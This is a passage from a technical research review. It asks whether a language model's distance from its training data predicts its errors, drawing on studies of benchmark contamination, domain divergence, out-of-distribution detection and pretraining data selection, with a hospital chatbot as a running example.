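To find out how duplicates affect test scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. They did this with MBPP, MuSR (long murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles about who owns what). To make semantic duplicates, they wrote a new story around the same clues for MuSR, paraphrased the puzzle for ZebraLogic, and reworded the task and wrote a different solution for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the half that Olmo 3 trained on and the second is for the other half.

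| Texts used for fine-tuning | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Closest training texts that were not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones, and they helped equally with mysteries that Olmo 3 had not trained on, so the model must have learned how to solve this kind of mystery rather than the answers to particular ones. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases made hardly any difference, and a version that also reordered the clues and replaced the categories lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half of these puzzles, so its score before fine-tuning was also contaminated.

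The study calls a gain shallow if it extends to other problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was a set of detective stories. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on them before fine-tuning and between 28% and 30% after training on duplicates. Guessing gives about 24%, so these stories may have been too hard to show an improvement. For MBPP, accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain was not shallow.

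A further experiment used a dose meant to be realistic. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125. After ten passes, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher than with ordinary examples alone in all three models tested:

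| Model | Ordinary examples only | With semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from a drop in accuracy without duplicates, from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass. The share of duplicates in the experiment also looks too high. If 4 in 10,000 texts duplicated each of the 257 MBPP problems, MBPP duplicates could make up as much as a tenth of the training data, which is hard to believe for a corpus of mostly web pages. The experiment shows that a 5% share of one type of puzzle can raise scores on that type, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much duplicates raise real benchmark scores.

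### Close texts that were not duplicates

The last row of the fine-tuning table bears most directly on novelty. If embedding distance measured relevant experience, training on the texts closest to a benchmark should improve accuracy on it. For MuSR, the researchers trained on the closest texts from two parts of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Accuracy went from 66.0% to 68.6% with one part and to 65.3% with the other, and chance could explain both changes.

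However, the closest text to MuSR had a cosine of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no similar mysteries in the data they searched. This shows that the nearest text in a corpus can be of no use, so a novelty score has to account for how far away the neighbour is and not just which text it is. The result does not show what training on texts with a cosine of 0.8 would have done.

The comparison with duplicates is also uneven in two ways. Olmo 3 had already trained on the closest texts, which came from its own fine-tuning data, so they had less to add than the duplicates, which were new to it. The duplicates also came with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and the closest texts may have lacked such reasoning. Replacing Claude with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini lowered MuSR accuracy by about 4 points, so the quality of the reasoning mattered.

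The MBPP test used texts that really were similar, but its results are too noisy to be conclusive. Accuracy on problems outside the training half was 53.6% after training on semantic duplicates and 48.8% after training on the closest other texts. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 4.8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%, far more than chance would explain. Most of the close matches were much easier logic puzzles of the same type. Training on them may have taught Olmo 3 to reason too briefly for ZebraLogic's harder puzzles, though the researchers did not test this. The embeddings placed the easy and hard puzzles near each other because they share a subject and a format, neither of which determines how much reasoning a puzzle takes.

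A similar mistake could happen in a hospital if a patient asks whether two drugs are safe to take together and the closest training text is a leaflet about both drugs that never mentions combining them. The small distance correctly reflects the shared subject, but the leaflet doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to read the leaflet to find that out, or have a language model judge it, as the researchers did with their candidates.

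## Does distance from training data predict worse performance?

A hospital that sends a doctor any question far from its chatbot's training data assumes that the chatbot's model does worse on what is new to it. This could mean several things. If the hospital opens a children's clinic, the average distance of the clinic's questions might predict how much the chatbot's accuracy drops there. Among the questions from a single morning, the more distant ones might be more likely to get wrong answers. And if developers add leaflets on children's medicine to the training data, bringing the clinic's questions closer to it, the answers might improve.

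Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, the chatbot might do worse on average at the new clinic even if distance is unrelated to which of that clinic's questions the chatbot gets wrong.

### Predicting the drop on a new dataset

Researchers call a body of text with its own subject, style or source a domain, and they call a distance between two domains a divergence. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 divergences, some computed from word counts and others from embeddings. A common word-based one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the frequencies of a word in the two domains and m is their average, then

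JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if both domains use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, if "dose" and "scene" were the only words, and one domain used them 75% and 25% of the time and the other 25% and 75%, the divergence would be 0.19.

Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one domain and tested it on another, for about 130 pairs of domains. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding the names of people, places and organisations, and telling positive reviews from negative ones. The table gives the correlation between some of the divergences and the drop in the model's score. A useful divergence has a high positive correlation.

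| Divergence | Computed from | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | Word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi | Word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| How well a classifier tells the domains apart | Embeddings | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, best version for names | Embeddings | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Difference between covariance matrices | Embeddings | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
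| Cosine distance | Embeddings | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Word frequencies predicted performance about as well as embeddings on two tasks and clearly better on reviews. Cosine distance was useless for part-of-speech tagging and reviews, and Kashyap and colleagues call it unreliable despite its popularity. The problem is probably cosine distance rather than the embeddings, since a classifier using the same model's embeddings predicted performance fairly well on all three tasks.

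Even the good correlations leave much of the variation in the performance drop unexplained. The highest correlation for parts of speech is 0.477, so the divergence accounts for about 23% of that variation (0.477 squared). Kashyap and colleagues also found that many texts lay as close to another dataset as to their own, so the datasets were not really distinct domains. They warn that a drop could then have another cause, such as a different share of positive reviews.

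### A harder domain or an unfamiliar one

A drop can also occur because the new domain is simply harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on the domain it trained on and 75 on a new one. The drop is 15 points. But if a model trained on the new domain scores only 80 there, then 10 of those points come from the difficulty of the domain, and at most 5 from its unfamiliarity. In general,

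source drop = target drop + difficulty gap

The source drop compares the model's score on the new domain with its score on the old one. The target drop compares the same new-domain score with that of a model trained on the new domain. The difficulty gap is the difference in score between a model trained and tested on the old domain and one trained and tested on the new domain.

Calderon and colleagues measured these quantities on seven tasks, each with five or six domains, such as reviews of books and of kitchen appliances. They measured the distance between texts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies, so their results don't directly test embedding distance. The table gives averages over their fine-tuned models, and its last three columns are rank correlations.

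| Task | Average divergence | Average drop, points | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difficulty gap and source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment about each feature of a product or service | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
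| Answering questions about a passage | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Writing questions about a passage | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Writing titles for reviews | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Similar distances can accompany a large drop in performance in one task and almost none in another. Calderon and colleagues report average divergences of 0.27 for sentiment about features and 0.30 for question answering, but F1 drops by an average of 23 points in the first task and 0.6 in the second. A hospital therefore can't use distance to predict how much accuracy it will lose without first measuring how the two are related in its own task.

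In six of the seven tasks, the difficulty gap predicts the source drop better than divergence does, partly because the difficulty gap is one of the two terms that make up the source drop. In the question-writing task, the target drop had a standard deviation of only 0.46 points, compared with 2.29 for the source drop, so nearly all the variation in the source drop had to come from difficulty. The correlation of 0.98 therefore reflects how little unfamiliarity mattered in this task and isn't evidence that the difficulty gap is a better warning signal. Computing the difficulty gap also requires labelled examples from the new domain, which computing a distance does not.

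Divergence correlates more strongly with the target drop than with the source drop in every task. One reason is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. Suppose book reviews are easier to classify than appliance reviews. Moving from books to appliances then adds the difference in difficulty to the source drop, and moving the other way subtracts it, but the divergence stays the same. No symmetric distance can predict this part of the source drop. Embedding distances from a reference set need not be symmetric, but they don't measure difficulty either.

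Calderon and colleagues also tested models such as GPT-4 with only four worked examples in the prompt, all from one domain. Divergence was nearly unrelated to the drops in performance, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.26. Divergence here was measured between the new text and the domain of the four examples, so these correlations are weak evidence about distance from the training data, which for GPT-4 are private.

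If the hospital can afford to have doctors check a few hundred of the new clinic's answers, it should do that first. The correlation between a fine-tuned model's score on the old domain and its score on the new one was never above 0.31. In five of the seven tasks, that second score had a correlation of at least 0.68 with the score of a model trained on the new domain. Labelled examples from a new domain are therefore valuable, though a distance can be useful when there are none yet.

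### One hundred questions

Knowing the chatbot's average accuracy isn't enough to decide which questions to send to a doctor. Suppose the chatbot receives 50 familiar questions and 50 new ones in one day, and gets 10 of each group wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags all 50 new questions and no familiar ones, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 1, but it catches only 10 of the 20 errors. Flagging 50 questions at random would catch as many on average. The chatbot's accuracy on the questions the detector doesn't flag is 80%, the same as its accuracy on all 100.

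For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC for finding errors is

½ + ½ (share of errors flagged − share of correct answers flagged)

In the example, the detector flags half of the errors (10 of 20) and half of the correct answers (40 of 80), so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5. A score that flagged exactly the 20 wrong answers would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting errors and 0.5 for telling new questions from familiar ones.

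Now suppose that new questions are harder for the chatbot, and it gets 16 of them wrong but only 4 of the familiar ones. The same detector then catches 80% of the errors, and accuracy on the unflagged questions rises to 92%. But it also flags 34 correct answers, and its AUROC for failure detection is only 0.69, even though the chatbot errs four times as often on new questions. To reach a higher AUROC, the detector would also have to rank questions within each group.

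### Summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest test of such a ranking for models that write text. The researchers fine-tuned PEGASUS to summarise BBC articles from XSUM and trained another model to translate English into French. For each text, they computed two relative Mahalanobis distances, using ordinary web text as the background. They based one on the average hidden state of the input and the other on that of the model's own output.

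They compared distance with perplexity, which here measures the model's uncertainty about the words of its own output. Perplexity was a poor OOD detector, with an AUROC of only 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. This means PEGASUS tended to be less uncertain about its summaries of these articles than about its summaries of BBC articles. The input distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on the same articles and at least 0.997 on forum posts and chat dialogues.

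Ren and colleagues measured summary quality by having three people rate each summary from 1 to 5. They used 100 summaries from each of four datasets: the BBC articles, the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. For translations they used BLEURT, an automatic score that agrees fairly well with human judgement. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with quality, which is the share of pairs put in the right order minus the share put in the wrong order. "Familiar" means texts from the training domain, and "all" adds the other datasets.

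| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and input distance | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

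Among the BBC articles alone, input distance was practically unrelated to summary quality. With 100 summaries, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction, so the correlations of 0.015 and 0.053 can't be distinguished from zero. Noisy ratings can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 with the same ratings. Familiar articles may differ too little in distance for a relationship to show.

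With all four datasets together, both distances had higher correlations than perplexity, probably mostly because they distinguish the datasets from one another. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, about three quarters of which compare summaries from different datasets. If PEGASUS summarises chat dialogues badly and BBC articles well, a score that only separates dialogues from articles will rank many pairs correctly, even if it can't distinguish better summaries from worse ones within each dataset. Such a score would resemble the perfect OOD detector in the example where the chatbot gets 16 new questions and 4 familiar questions wrong.

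Output distance can also depend on the quality of a summary, not only on its novelty. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as those that repeat themselves, look unlike the good summaries in the training data. If so, a bad summary of a familiar article could have a large output distance. Input distance avoids this problem, but its advantage over perplexity, 0.336 against 0.300, is small enough to be due to chance.

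Distance is more useful when combined with perplexity. Ren and colleagues converted each score into a percentile rank and added the two ranks, so a summary at the 60th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 150. Across all the summaries, adding output distance raised the correlation from 0.300 to 0.415. If there were no ties, this would mean the share of pairs in the right order rose from 65% to 71%. On BBC articles, the combination did no better than perplexity alone.

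Perplexity and distance complement each other because they fail in different cases. Perplexity's correlation with quality fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Ren and colleagues interpret perplexity as a measure of ambiguity in the text and distance as a measure of missing training data. That fits the results, though the output distance also picks up some defects unrelated to missing data.

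They also simulated a system that withholds its worst-scoring outputs, and measured the average quality of the rest. For summaries, distance beat perplexity at almost every withholding rate. For translations, distance beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of outputs, which few services could accept. The combined score was best at nearly every rate in both tasks.

Text from a new source can still resemble the training data and be translated well. The legal texts in one translation dataset came from outside the training data, but input distance gave an AUROC of only 0.389 for detecting them, meaning that their distances were usually smaller than those of in-domain test sentences. They also shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, and their translations were among the best.

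These results concern distance from the data for a single task. PEGASUS had already trained on a large amount of general text before Ren and colleagues fine-tuned it, and their distances use that text only as a background for comparison. The results therefore can't show how a chatbot's errors depend on distance from all its training data.

### Rulers in skin photographs

The difference between detecting new inputs and detecting errors is sharper in medical images. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on photographs of skin without a ruler in the frame, then tested them on photographs with one. They also trained classifiers on breast ultrasound images without written annotations and tested them on annotated ones. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance of an image's features with the classifier's top probability. Each figure is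 an AUROC averaged over five training runs.

| Images and network | New images, distance | New images, top probability | Errors, distance | Errors, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.769 | 0.493 | 0.621 | 0.640 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.527 | 0.663 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.624 |

In all four cases, distance was better at finding new images but worse at finding errors. With ultrasound, it found errors hardly better than chance. A ruler makes a photograph look different but doesn't necessarily make the skin harder to judge, so a detector that responds to rulers can flag many correct diagnoses.

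Anthony and Kamnitsas applied the distance to an early layer of the network, which registers simple visual features such as lines. This helps in finding rulers. They report that distance did comparatively badly at finding errors whichever layer they used, not only at the early layer, where this might be expected.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the rulers and annotations out of all 478 images to see whether the diagnosis changed. Some diagnoses were right only with the ruler or annotation present. A measure of failure detection counts these as successes, even though the classifier was right for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. Distance can therefore be useful even when it does not find more errors, because it identifies correct answers that may have been luck. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend first discarding images with large distances, then those with low confidence. The remaining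 diagnoses were more accurate and fewer of them depended on artefacts, but the combination rejected more images than either test alone.

Distance predicted errors much better in another study of images. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, embedded all the ImageNet training images with a separate embedding model. They accepted a classifier's answer on a new photograph only if at least N training images lay within distance L of the photograph. They chose N and L on one part of ImageNet-V2, a later collection with the same classes, and tested the rule on another part.

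The classifier DeiT-Base had an accuracy of 69.6% without a filter. Kazanskii and Kasianov varied L so that the filter accepted from 10% to 100% of the photographs. They scored the filter by the share of the possible gain in accuracy it achieved over this range, where 1 would mean that every accepted answer was right. With embeddings from a version of DINOv2, the score was 0.449, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 83% over the range (0.696 + 0.449 × 0.304 = 0.833). With embeddings from the smaller MobileNet-V2, the score was 0.194, or an average accuracy of about 75%.

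The two studies tested different kinds of change. A ruler changes an image's background, while photographs in ImageNet-V2 can differ from the training images in what they depict or how clearly they depict it. For example, a dog seen from above may be far from every training image and also hard to recognise. Kazanskii and Kasianov also had more than a million reference images and a strong separate encoder, whereas Anthony and Kamnitsas had at most about 1,260 and used the features of the classifier under test. Distance is therefore more likely to predict errors if it reflects features that matter to the task, but evidence from photographs is weak evidence that the gains would be as large with language.

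### Training on text closer to the task

Even if distance ranks errors poorly, changing the training data might still change performance. Training GPT-2 on retrieved neighbours improved its predictions, while fine-tuning Olmo 3 on close texts that were not duplicates did little for its accuracy on murder mysteries. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study that began at Apple, tests the idea at a much larger scale. It proposes a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which selects pretraining text in four steps:

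1. Embed more than 14,000 training questions from benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents.
2. For each question, rank the documents by cosine similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fast word-based classifier to recognise documents with scores in the top tenth.
4. Apply the classifier to the whole collection and keep the 10% of the text that it rates highest.

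The selected documents were not near-copies of the questions, since even the best-ranked ones had cosine similarities of only about 0.5. The classifier sorted only about three quarters of validation documents correctly, so it is also an imperfect substitute for the embeddings.

The researchers trained more than 500 models and expressed BETR's benefit as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means a model needs half as much computation to reach the same accuracy. On ten standard benchmarks, BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text on two web collections. Against DCLM-Baseline, a filter that selects text resembling good explanations and instructions, its multiplier was 1.8 on one collection and 2.5 on the other. These figures cover training runs from 10¹⁹ to 10²² floating-point operations.

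Some of the benefit remained when the test benchmarks had played no role in the selection. The researchers selected text using 39 other benchmarks, then tested the models on the original ten. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the DCLM-RefinedWeb collection. For the last column, the text was selected using questions from the training sets of the same ten benchmarks.

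| Benchmark | No filter | Text close to 39 other benchmarks | Text close to these ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 54.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 43.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| HellaSwag, likely continuations of a text | 60.5 | 58.3 | 63.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 80.7 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 73.2 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
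| Average of all ten | 63.3 | 65.0 | 66.5 |

Training on text close to the other 39 benchmarks raised the average but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA. Models trained on text close to the ten benchmarks did worse on the other 39, averaging 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline and 46.4% for text selected with those 39 benchmarks.

Selecting text for a single benchmark made the trade-off clearer. In shorter training runs, models trained on text close to TriviaQA reached an accuracy of 48.8% on TriviaQA, 42.2% on MMLU and 50.4% on HellaSwag. Models trained on text close to HellaSwag reached 61.5% on HellaSwag, but only 15.6% on TriviaQA. Their 28.7% on MMLU was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

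These comparisons are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the researchers controlled the training data and kept the amount of text the same. They also tested models trained without passages that shared wording with the test questions, and the average score fell only from 62.5% to 62.3%, so copied test questions explain little of the gain. Reworded copies could still contribute, because the filter matched sequences of words.

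Other things also changed along with closeness. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline raised the average from 63.3% to 64.8% without measuring embedding distance from benchmark questions, so improving the general quality of the text produced a gain almost half as large as BETR's 3.2 points. Subject was not decisive. In the shorter runs, selecting documents close to generated mathematics problems raised the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 60.4%, although MMLU is the only one that contains much mathematics. Perhaps the selected pages shared the problems' question-and-answer format.

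For this selection, closeness to an individual question was more informative than closeness to the centre of the set. Ranking documents by their closeness to any single question gave 62.2%, compared with 58.2% when the ranking favoured closeness to many questions and 58.3% when one average embedding replaced all the questions. The choice of embedding model mattered less, with averages between 60.1% and 62.5% for the four tested.

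The value of strict selection fell as the models grew. The researchers compared keeping the closest 3%, 10% or 30% of the text with keeping all of it, and fitted a formula for the best percentage F at a training computation of C operations:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

| Training computation | Best of the tested percentages | Percentage from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3% | 4% |
| 10²² | 10% | 13% |
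| 10²³ | 30% | 22% |

The last row is partly extrapolated, since the runs behind the fit used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the best percentage by about 1.8, so a larger model benefits from text too distant to be worth including for a smaller one. A larger training run also uses up the closest text sooner and gains more from variety, so the higher percentage does not show that distance stops mattering in large models.

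BETR also changes the data for a whole benchmark at once. The averages don't show whether the model learned to answer the same questions that gained the closest new documents, so they can't establish that distance predicts error on individual questions.

### Length, difficulty, wrong labels and general skills

Distance can be linked to error because of other properties that vary with it. Length is easy to overlook, but it can be predicted very well from the average of a sentence's token vectors. For example, a chatbot might get 10% of short questions and 30% of long ones wrong, whatever their distance. If 80% of distant questions are long but only 20% of near ones are, the chatbot's error rate will be 26% on distant questions and 14% on near ones. Distance then appears to almost double the risk of error, although it has no effect among questions of equal length. Comparing near and distant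 questions of similar length would remove this false link.

Difficulty is harder to hold constant, because questions about rare diseases are uncommon in training data but may also require more steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues separate difficulty from rarity for whole domains by training a model on each domain, which isn't possible for a single question. Researchers could instead estimate a question's difficulty by testing several other models with different training data, or by having doctors rate it. Neither method is perfect. The other models' training data, for instance, probably lack the same rare topics.

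Wrong reference answers can also make the chatbot seem less accurate on distant questions. Suppose it gets 10% of both near and distant questions wrong. Many people have checked the answers to common questions, so 2% of the near questions have a wrong reference answer, compared with 10% of the distant ones. If the chatbot's answer never matches a wrong reference answer, its measured error rate will be about 12% on near questions and 19% on distant ones. The hospital should therefore have a doctor recheck a sample of apparent errors from both groups.

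Some distant inputs need only a general skill, which weakens the link between distance and worse performance. A patient might ask the chatbot to put the invented drug names Zorvaline, Abrecor and Mithrazol in alphabetical order. The names appear nowhere in the training data, but the model only needs to know how to sort. The small drops that Calderon and colleagues found in question answering may have a similar explanation. The answer, if there is one, is in the passage given to the model, so a model trained on history passages can find answers in science passages without having learned any science. By contrast, deciding what a reviewer thinks of each feature of a laptop requires knowing the words for those features, which a model trained on restaurant reviews has had little chance to learn.

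The differences between benchmarks in the BETR results are compatible with this. On the other web collection, Nemotron-CC, the compute multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, which tests school science, 5.2 for MMLU, and only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests language understanding. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in certain documents. PIQA is a partial exception to the division between knowledge and general skill, because it tests common sense about physical tasks but had a multiplier of 9.5. Its questions may depend on practical advice concentrated on certain kinds of web page.

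This implies that error should rise more steeply with distance for questions that need a particular fact than for questions that need a widely used skill. Mixing both kinds in one test would obscure the relationship between distance and error, and the result would depend on the proportion of each.

### A test on a language model's own pretraining data

A direct test would relate a language model's error on each question to that question's distance from the model's own pretraining corpus. Olmo 3 would be suitable because its training data are public. Researchers could proceed as follows:

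1. Collect several thousand questions with carefully checked answers, including questions about particular facts and questions that need only a general skill.
2. Embed the training corpus in chunks and find each question's nearest neighbours, using at least three embedding models.
3. Have a language model or a person read the closest neighbours and mark any that contain the answer. A question whose answer the model has read should count separately, because it may test memory more than the effect of distance.
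4. Sample ten answers to each question and record the share that are wrong, which is a steadier measure than a single answer.
5. Record each question's length, its perplexity under Olmo 3 and its difficulty for other models.
6. Fit a model in which p is the probability of a wrong answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·distance + c·length + d·perplexity + e·difficulty

The coefficient b would show whether distance still predicts errors among questions with the same length, perplexity and difficulty. If distance is measured in standard deviations and b is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of an error by 1.65, which would raise a 20% risk to about 29%. The researchers should fit b separately for facts and for general skills, and compute the AUROC for errors on new questions with and without distance as a predictor. If b is positive but adding distance barely raises the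 AUROC, distance would be of little use to the hospital, because perplexity and the other measures would already identify most of the same questions.

The test would need many questions to reliably detect a moderate difference in error rates. If the true error rates were 20% for the nearer half and 25% for the farther half, the researchers would need about 1,100 questions in each half for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

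Such a study would still be observational, and some unmeasured property could make a question both distant and hard. An experiment could avoid this by training a small model from scratch. The researchers would choose half of the questions at random, remove the documents closest to them from the corpus and add an equal amount of unrelated text. The two halves would then differ in distance, but only by chance in length, difficulty or the quality of their reference answers. If the model made more errors on the questions whose closest documents were removed, the removal would be the cause. The experiment would have to remove entire groups of related documents, since a fact on one removed page may also appear on hundreds of others.
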